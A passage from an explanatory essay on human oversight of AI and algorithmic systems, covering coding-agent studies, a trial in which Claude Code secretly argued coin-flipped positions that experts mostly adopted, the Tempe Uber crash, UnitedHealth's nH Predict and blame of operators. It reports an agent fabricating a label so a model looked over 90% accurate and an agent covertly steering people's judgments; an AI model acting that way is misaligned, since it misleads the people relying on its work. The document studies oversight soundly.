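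Left to itself, the agent made up the missing "left the company" label from some of the data, then predicted that label from the same data. This is like assuming that everyone who works late is about to resign, then finding that working late predicts resignation. The resulting model appears to be over 90% accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts who actually leaves.

Fifteen of the 20 participants produced a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the 11 people who made them noticed it. Of those who produced a model, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts had the flaw in theirs, so the rates would have been equal if one more novice had avoided it. But only two participants showed that they had noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists with high expertise.

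Expertise made a clearer difference to whether people understood their own work. On five questions about what they had built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the low-scoring experts had left most of the work to the agent. One handed the job to three sub-agents and ran out of time before he could review their output. An expert who doesn't review the work is no better an overseer than a novice, and the agent made it easy to skip the review.

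Ma and colleagues also asked participants to find errors in a finished analysis without using AI. About 70% noticed that it wrongly left out people who had not adopted the tool under study. Nobody noticed that it reported correlations of about −.005, which is practically zero, and then described what a negative correlation would mean. Choosing a different overseer from these 20 people would not have helped with errors like that one.

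The study is small and participants rated their own expertise, so its results are only suggestive. Two findings from Anthropic are consistent with them. In interviews about how people check Claude's work, the main obstacle people described was not knowing enough about the subject, rather than the time pressure Anthropic had expected. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analyzed, experts in the subject matter succeeded more often and recovered from errors more easily, while coding skill mattered less. But success rates don't measure how often people catch the agent's mistakes, and experts may succeed partly because they give the agent better instructions at the start.

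### A trial with coin flips

Expertise should matter most when a decision calls for judgment and has no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

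Each participant spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse whether an advisory service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. They then recommended whether to expand the service or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, and the choice of method could change the estimate by several points.

In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) lists the four choices they faced. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' levels of output, with statistical adjustments, or compare changes in output on farms that enrolled and farms that didn't. They could assess only the enrolled farms or the whole membership, and they could weight farms equally or by output.

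For each of these choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. So 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it, and 14% did when the agent favoured the alternative. That gives a correlation of about .72 between the agent's preference and the participant's choice, larger than any effect of a setting in the earlier comparison. The researchers registered four comparisons, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

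| What the agent's preference changed | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option participants chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below .001 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below .001 |
| Whether they recommended expanding or ending the service | 17 points | .069 |
| Whether they recommended something their own estimate didn't support | 23 points | .110 |

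The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation could therefore be chance. But the sides it took on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An overseer who checked only the final recommendation would have missed the agent's part in those earlier choices.

Participants' own accounts would not have revealed any of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They may have been right in a sense, since a person can adopt an argument they find convincing. The trial can't distinguish people who were convinced from people who went along.

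For the same reason, the 86% is not a failure rate. Competent analysts could defend either option, so participants who agreed with the agent did not miss an error or approve a harmful recommendation. KIberblick also notes that the agent had instructions to take a side and usually did so before the participant had. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. People may defer much less when they already have a view or when the agent is plainly wrong. Still, when the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched.

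### What a null result from 50 people can exclude

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, states that neither research experience, self-rated skill, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. The report gives no estimates, but the trial's size allows a rough calculation of how large an effect the trial could have missed.

Just under a third of participants, or about 16, had at most two years' professional experience. They made about 64 of the 200 analytical choices, and the other 34 people made about 136. If both groups really followed the agent 86% of the time, the standard error of the difference between them would be:

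√(0.86 × 0.14 × (1/64 + 1/136)) = 5.3 percentage points

Only a difference of more than about 10 points would then be statistically significant. Suppose the less experienced group truly follows the agent 93% of the time and the rest 83%. The rest would resist more than twice as often, yet the difference would not reach significance about half the time in a trial of this size, and would do so even less often if each person's four choices tended to be alike.

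The trial is even less informative about self-rated skill. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), all participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. The less skilled group therefore had about five people and a margin of error of at least 16 points. For trust, a correlation from 50 people has a margin of about .28 on either side of zero. A trial of that size would miss a correlation of .30, the top of Mischel's range, between a trait and deference more than 40% of the time.

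The result does rule out the possibility that experience made people immune. Participants resisted the agent in about 28 of the 200 choices. Even if all 28 came from the more experienced group, that group would still have followed the agent 79% of the time.

### Can a questionnaire identify a careful overseer?

Psychologists have tried to measure how readily people become complacent around machines. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who ran the flight-simulator study of complacency, also published a questionnaire on people's potential for it. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues updated the idea in 2019 with 475 online respondents. Scores on their new scale of attitudes to monitoring correlated at −.42 with complacency. They measured complacency by asking respondents what they thought they would do in hypothetical situations, so the correlation is between two sets of questionnaire answers.

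People can also misjudge how they will oversee an AI. Ma and colleagues asked participants how much control they usually kept when working with agents, then rated how much they kept in the study's task on the same five-point scale. The 12 novices overestimated their control by about one point on average. One designer described his work as human-led but sent the agent only two prompts, the second asking whether the result met all the requirements. Experts' estimates were about right on average. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the gap, because participants had described their usual work.

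Trust had a similar problem. Participants who began with more trust in AI ended up more confident in their output, with a rank correlation of .68, and more satisfied with using AI, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid than others'. An employer who gave applicants this questionnaire would learn who was likely to feel good about the AI's work, but not who was likely to find its mistakes. Participants with more expertise also tended to trust AI more, and only one of the 20 was both expert and sceptical, so the study can't show whether sceptical experts make better overseers.

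René Riedl's 2022 review of 58 studies helps explain why personality predicts attitudes better than it predicts oversight. Riedl distinguished four levels: broad traits such as conscientiousness, a general readiness to trust, trust in a particular system, and acting on that system's recommendations. Many studies link one level to the next. If each level correlated at .40 with the next and influenced later ones only through it, the correlation between the broad trait and the behaviour would be .40 × .40 × .40, or about .06.

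Some traits seem to affect whether people follow AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on fluid intelligence or on need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thought) were less likely to. Enjoying effortful thought may help a person tell right advice from wrong, while distrust of AI may only make them more likely to reject its advice, whether or not it is right.

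A 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little background in AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least background in AI tended slightly to avoid its advice, while the tendency to over-rely levelled off among those with the most. An employer who looked for a straight-line correlation between knowledge and deference could miss this pattern. A short introductory course might even move staff from avoiding AI advice to over-relying on it, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned.

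General research on job performance offers some guidance for hiring overseers. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that scores on job knowledge tests correlate with performance at about .40, compared with about .19 for conscientiousness. Performance in those studies was mostly measured by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor who never hears about missed harms may rate a fast, agreeable reviewer highly. Conscientiousness could also be a drawback in one respect, if Bègue's finding that conscientious people gave stronger shocks is right. Still, an employer with time for only one test should test job knowledge, such as whether the applicant can understand a pain specialist's letter.

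### Judges and child-welfare screeners

The best evidence that overseers differ comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. The judges received cases more or less at random, so none had systematically easier cases. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the economists estimated this by comparing judges who released many people with judges who released few.

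When the judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

These judges worked under similar rules with the same algorithm, so the setting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The result also shows that an average can be a poor description of a group of overseers. A court that went by the average would take away the judges' power to overrule, and would lose the overrides of the 10% who improved on the algorithm. Keeping only those judges' overrides would be better, but the court would first need enough cases from each judge to tell skill from luck.

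Call screeners at a child-abuse hotline used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2022 that senior screeners were far more likely than newer ones to order an investigation, even for cases with the same score and similar characteristics. Newer screeners' decisions also followed the scores more closely.

The first difference seems to be that senior staff need less suspicion to act. The second is harder to interpret. Senior screeners had more years of practice than newer staff, but they had also learned the job before the agency introduced the tool. Turnover in this work is high, and those who stayed may always have been different from those who left. A decision that departs from a risk score also isn't necessarily wrong. The study shows that two screeners who see the same score can make different decisions,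 but it doesn't show which of them protected more children.

### Users after hundreds of sessions

People also oversee an AI system differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

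Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who no longer get prompts have few ways to object except interrupting, so they may interrupt more often without paying closer attention. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. In a sample that Claude classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

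It is also uncertain whether individual users changed their habits. In a group of 1,000 new users, 200 might always let the agent run freely and 800 might never do so. If all 200 were still using it after 750 sessions but only 300 of the others were, the share who let it run freely would have risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing. Following the same users throughout would rule this out. The agent also improved over these months, which gave careful users a good reason to approve less by hand.

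### When the work wears away the skill

Overseers can also become less skilled at a task after working with AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

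A fall of six points is about a fifth of the detection rate. Loss of skill is one good explanation, as the doctors may have got used to having the AI point things out. A heavier workload is another. The study compared two periods, and the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed between the periods.

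Experiments provide firmer evidence of an effect, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of help from AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short for people to forget arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues suggest that they come to expect immediate answers. If so, the trials show a change in willingness to persist. If that change fades by the next morning, an employer could deal with it by scheduling some work without AI.

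New staff, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. The trade publication PPC Land describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI assistance finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand.

These effects make it hard to separate the overseer from the setting. Suppose our Medicare reviewer could interpret a specialist's letter when she started, but has spent two years reading the software's summaries instead. A test of her ability would now give a low d', and her employer might conclude that he had hired the wrong person. But a replacement who could interpret the letters might score just as low after two years of reading the same summaries.

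## What do real failures show, and why is the operator usually blamed?

An employer who wrongly blames a reviewer for a low catch rate can discover the mistake by testing whether her replacement does any better. Investigators and prosecutors can't run that test after a death, but they still have to choose between blaming the person and blaming the setting. The best-documented example is a road death in Arizona, where cameras and sensors recorded both the machine and the person overseeing it.

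### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and take over if the software failed, but the software acted without waiting for her approval. According to The Parliament Magazine, it alerted her to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

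The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait one second before braking, to rule out a false alarm and let the operator take over.

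Vasquez had been looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

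But several of Uber's decisions mattered in the same way.

| Safeguard | Its state that night | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's attention | On the road for about two-thirds of the trip | Operator |
| Second operator | Removed about five months earlier | Uber |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software drove | Uber |
| Uber's emergency braking | Delayed by a second, and not used just to soften a crash | Uber |
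| Checks of the in-car video | Rare | Uber |

Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its own braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product, but an independent research centre also found in tests that the system would have avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

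Uber had given the operator a tablet that made it easier to record events and then removed the second operator, which allowed the company to run more cars. Vasquez looked at her phone for about 34% of the trip. If a second person had looked away equally often and independently, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time. The benefit of a second operator could have been smaller, because each might have relied on the other, or larger, because few people would watch television at work beside a colleague.

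Uber banned phones and filmed its operators, but managers usually looked at the video only after someone had reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, though with so few checks the true number could have been much higher. The official penalty was dismissal, but nine of the 18 got retraining instead. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had never been reprimanded, and in late 2017 she received a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

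She had also completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Even if 4% of trips ended in disaster, an operator would have about a 5% chance of completing 73 without one, so her safe trips were weak evidence of safety. The true risk was far lower. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and if one trip in 50,000 ends in a death, an operator who makes 73 trips has about a 1 in 700 chance of being in the car when it happens. Almost everyone who watches television on that job will therefore never have a fatal crash, and will conclude from experience that watching is safe.

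### How the criminal case ended

The county attorney's office that reviewed Uber's conduct found "no basis for criminal liability" for the corporation, according to KQED's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the court could reduce her felony conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The three years ended in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the court has reduced the conviction.

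The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The defence also disputed what she had been looking at, saying that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but data from the tablet showed no interaction at the time.

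The operator pleaded guilty, so no trial tested these accounts. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber also reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. The operator is therefore the only person convicted, and neither case produced a ruling on how far Uber was at fault.

### Staff who had reasons to agree

When overseers approve or reject individual decisions, their employer can penalize them for one of the two answers. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleges something close to this. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage, private insurance that replaces standard Medicare.

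The health news site STAT found that naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* adds that staff who did not comply reportedly risked losing their jobs.

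One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, she could give one of them two extra days only by sending others home early. Even an algorithm that was right on average would be harmful, because patients recover at different speeds and the target would cut short the stays of those who recover slowly. A braver or more skilled case manager could have spotted more of these patients, but she would have missed her target by helping them.

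UnitedHealth disputes this account. Its Optum division says that the tool only supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Both depend on whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over performance reviews and pay data for the staff involved, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those records could show whether the company rewarded staff for agreeing with the algorithm. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that September, the company denied the main allegations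 and pointed out that the court had not certified a class. The court had not yet ruled on whether the algorithm displaced physicians' judgment.

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, as testimony to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025) recounts. This is weaker evidence about the case than it looks, because the increase coincided with the pandemic and UnitedHealth's takeover of naviHealth as well as the use of nH Predict. The rate also measures how often the insurer refused requests for care, whereas the alleged targets concerned how long patients stayed.

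The other statistic is the algorithm's claimed "90% error rate", which Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, found circulating again on social media. The figure comes from the complaint, where it refers to refusals that were reversed on appeal. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't. KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post-acute care* suggests that reversal rates may also be high because insurers prefer to give in before an independent reviewer sees the case, since losing there hurts their quality ratings.

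The records may never show what staff felt they had to do. The Senate investigators wrote about "informal pressure campaigns on employees" over patients' length of stay, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’* notes that insurers probably did not document these campaigns.

The UK Home Office's IPIC software puts milder pressure on officials to accept its recommendations about which immigration cases to pursue and what action to take. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to these reports, officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation when they rejected certain recommendations, but didn't have to explain accepting one. The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules,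 does not use machine learning, and has every recommendation reviewed by a caseworker.

If a written explanation takes five minutes, an official who rejects ten recommendations a day spends 50 minutes writing explanations, time that a colleague who accepts everything can spend on other cases. The Home Office may have had a good reason to ask for explanations, since they could help it correct the tool. It could have got the same benefit without favouring acceptance by making both answers take equal work. The manuals show what the software required, but not how many bad recommendations officials accepted because of it.

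Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks at Poland's job centres had changed the category an algorithm assigned for about 0.58% of job seekers. If the algorithm put even 5% of people in the wrong category, clerks could have corrected at most 12% of its mistakes. A clerk might also have got the category she wanted by entering a job seeker's answers differently, which would not count as a change. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme on data protection grounds, holding that parliament, not a minister, had to specify what data the job centres could collect for profiling. The government abolished profiling the next year, so the court never had to decide whether the clerks' oversight was adequate.

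The most serious allegations concern the Israeli military. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify each target.

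If the officers' account is accurate, their check could catch only the errors in which the system had picked out a woman. A more conscientious officer doing the same 20-second check would have caught almost no additional errors. The military's denial does not disprove the account, because officers can skip verification even when a rule requires it, as happened with Uber's phone ban. But the allegations come from anonymous witnesses, and the public has no logs to check them against.

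### When agreeing protects the overseer

Staff may also follow a recommendation because it protects them if things go wrong. In a 2023 working paper, the economist Alex Albright studied this among bail judges in Kentucky. Some defendants' files came with a recommendation for release without money bail, based on a risk score, and others did not. Albright used this difference to separate the recommendation's effect from the score's. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made judges about 40% more likely to make a lenient decision.

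Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge personally. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, but she can point to the official recommendation if she followed it. Albright inferred this motive from the pattern of decisions. Judges may also have read the recommendation as a sign of what lawmakers or their superiors wanted.

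A simple model shows how much difference such protection could make. Let F be the blame an overseer expects if she follows a recommendation that turns out to be harmful, and O the blame she expects if she overrides a sound one. If she thinks the recommendation has a probability p of being harmful and cares only about blame, she will override it when pF is greater than (1 − p)O, which means when:

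p > O / (F + O)

If an operator wants to minimize her expected blame, and would be blamed equally for following a harmful recommendation and for overriding a good one, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely than not to be harmful. If she would be blamed only half as much for following because the advice was official, she has to be 67% sure it is harmful before she overrides it. If she would be blamed a quarter as much, she has to be 80% sure. She therefore catches a smaller share of harmful recommendations.

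This protection is not always bad for the public. When a judge detains someone who would have done no harm, nobody finds out, so judges who fear blame may detain too many people. A lenient recommendation can partly correct that. The reviewer of a Medicare refusal is in a worse position, because her employer sees every refusal she rejects, while the harm to a patient who loses treatment may go unnoticed.

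### Why the blame falls on a person

Albright's judges expected less blame if they followed the machine. But when a harm becomes a scandal, observers often blame the human more than the machine or the company. Psychologists have identified several reasons, but not all of them explain why people blame the operator in particular.

Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer a person's character or beliefs from behaviour that the situation largely explains. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real attitudes on a scale from 10 to 70. When the writers had freely chosen a side, the average guesses were about 60 for the supporters and 17 for the opponents. When the students knew that the writers had been assigned a side, the averages were still 44 and 23, about half the original gap. Someone who sees from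 a log that a reviewer approved everything may similarly decide that she is careless, even after hearing about her quota.

Hindsight makes such judgments harsher. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the anaesthetic care in a set of cases where patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

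But hindsight affects judgments of organisations too. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those who didn't know the outcome, 24% thought the precaution necessary, compared with 57% of those who knew a flood had followed. So hindsight can explain why people blame somebody after a disaster, but not why they blame the operator rather than her employer.

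In 1971 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people generally explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character. Bertram Malle tested this in a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies and found almost no difference overall, with average effects between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, so textbooks were wrong to treat the difference as a general law. It did appear for negative events, however, and reversed for positive ones. After a harmful approval, an overseer may therefore be more likely than an investigator to blame the situation. Malle's result doesn't rule out correspondence bias, because observers can put too much weight on character even if people judge themselves in the same way.

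People may blame a human more for a mistake when that human works with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human (a correlation of about .12 to .33). The effect appeared even when participants imagined that they were the human.

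Participants saw the AI as having less freedom to choose, and this statistically accounted for the effect in the experiment that tested it, while how much they thought the AI had a mind did not. The studies were not preregistered, and all used imagined bank cases. They also compared teammates, so they cannot show whether people would have blamed the bank more than its employee. Participants had nothing to lose by accepting imagined guilt, whereas Vasquez had reason to blame Uber.

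The operator is also easier to prosecute. A prosecutor can show a jury a video of her looking at a phone in breach of a clear rule. The decision to put her in the car alone involved many people, happened months earlier, and may have broken no law. Software cannot stand trial, and a company can pay to settle. Htin argues that courts are especially likely to judge AI accidents by their outcome, because experts often cannot reconstruct why the software failed. In Tempe, the NTSB did reconstruct the failure, timed to fractions of a second, but the operator still took most of the legal consequences.

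The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She developed the idea from earlier disasters, including the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Much of the criticism of that crash fell on the pilots, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

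The idea fits the criminal case in Tempe better than it fits the official inquiry. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. But only two of its 19 findings were mainly about her conduct, and most of the others dealt with Uber or regulators. None of its six recommendations was about punishing or selecting operators. The NTSB also states that it does not assign blame, although Newsday reported the probable cause as the "main cause". Much of the problem comes from the format, which puts one cause first, so readers who stop early miss the others. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises the NTSB for naming the operator as the cause after explaining why anyone's vigilance would have declined. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the person's mind.

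### Does the system approach excuse negligence?

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known argument against this way of assigning blame. In a 2000 British Medical Journal article, he distinguished two approaches to error. People who take the person approach trace accidents to forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and respond with discipline, retraining and new rules. Those who take the system approach expect people to make mistakes and ask why the defences failed to stop those mistakes from causing harm.

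Reason compared those defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. If five independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all five fail in one case in 100,000. Removing two of them raises the risk a hundredfold, to one in 1,000, even if the people who remain are as careful as before. But real safeguards are rarely independent. Uber's software held back its brakes on the assumption that the operator was watching, so both defences could fail if the operator looked away.

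In a statement attached to the report, NTSB board member Bruce Landsberg attributed "complacency" to both Uber and its operator. Uber had dropped the second person partly because the tests were going well, just as Vasquez's uneventful trips made it seem safe to look away. Disciplining her would not address Uber's complacency.

One objection is that this reasoning can excuse anybody. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost raised a version of this objection about hospitals in 2009. They supported the system approach for honest mistakes, but argued that doctors who repeatedly ignore a proven rule, such as washing their hands, should be penalized once the hospital has made the rule easy to follow. James Reason also accepted that some unsafe acts deserve punishment, and he distinguished errors from violations, in which a person knowingly breaks a rule.

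Vasquez's conduct looks more like a violation. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she cannot have turned to it because that evening's monitoring had worn down her attention. This timing conflicts with Htin's explanation that her distraction came from the decline in vigilance that comes with passive monitoring. Months of uneventful trips may have convinced her that the risk was small, which would help explain her choice but would not make it an accident.

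Reason recommended judging such cases with the substitution test. The test is whether other people with the same training would probably have done the same in the same position. If most would have, punishing one of them will not make the next one safer. A weakness of the test is that it would excuse people for breaking any rule that everybody breaks. It also has no clear answer in the Tempe case. Uber could have found out how many of its operators watched their phones by reviewing a random sample of its video, but it didn't do so before the crash.

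Uber could be fully responsible for removing safeguards and Vasquez fully responsible for watching television, because blaming one does not require blaming the other less. The system approach is most convincing as advice on prevention. Uber followed it when testing resumed. The company put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

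### Cases that nobody investigates

These cases show how oversight can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it does or which cause matters most. Nobody randomly assigned operators to Uber's cars or gave a random group of naviHealth staff a looser target. If naviHealth's critics are right, the staff who objected most strongly may have left first, leaving a group more compliant than the average person would have been under the same pressure. Albright's study of judges is a partial exception, because similar cases came with and without a recommendation.

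Inquiries also start from cases where harm occurred. To estimate how much phone use raised the risk of a crash, Uber would have needed to know how often operators used their phones on the thousands of trips that ended safely. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine mentions people who took over from self-driving cars in time and child-welfare staff who corrected bad advice. Its author wants randomised trials of oversight before a high-risk system goes into use.

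When an overseer prevents an accident, there is usually nothing to investigate. Uber's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode include one in which an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator took control and steered clear of it, but the event was recorded because the test car then hit a parked car.

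## Which changes make overseers catch more harmful recommendations?

Accident inquiries rarely count the errors that overseers catch, but experimenters can count them all by planting the errors themselves. Researchers have done this to test several ways of getting people to check an AI's advice. One of the best known is to have overseers record their own answer before they see the AI's.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

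Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 online participants who had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Psychologists call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions.

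When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced an obstacle. The obstacles raised the share who named the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But participants with no AI got 49% right on the same meals, so the obstacles reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short wait.

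Accuracy over all the meals was 57% with the obstacles and 56% without them. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That drop may be due to chance, but if it is real, it would outweigh the gain on wrong advice when the AI rarely makes errors. If 2% of the advice were wrong, for example, gaining 19 points on wrong advice and losing five on right advice would reduce overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. The obstacles would then be worthwhile only if a mistake on wrong advice did at least 13 times as much harm as a mistake on right advice.

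*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later, less encouraging experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thought.

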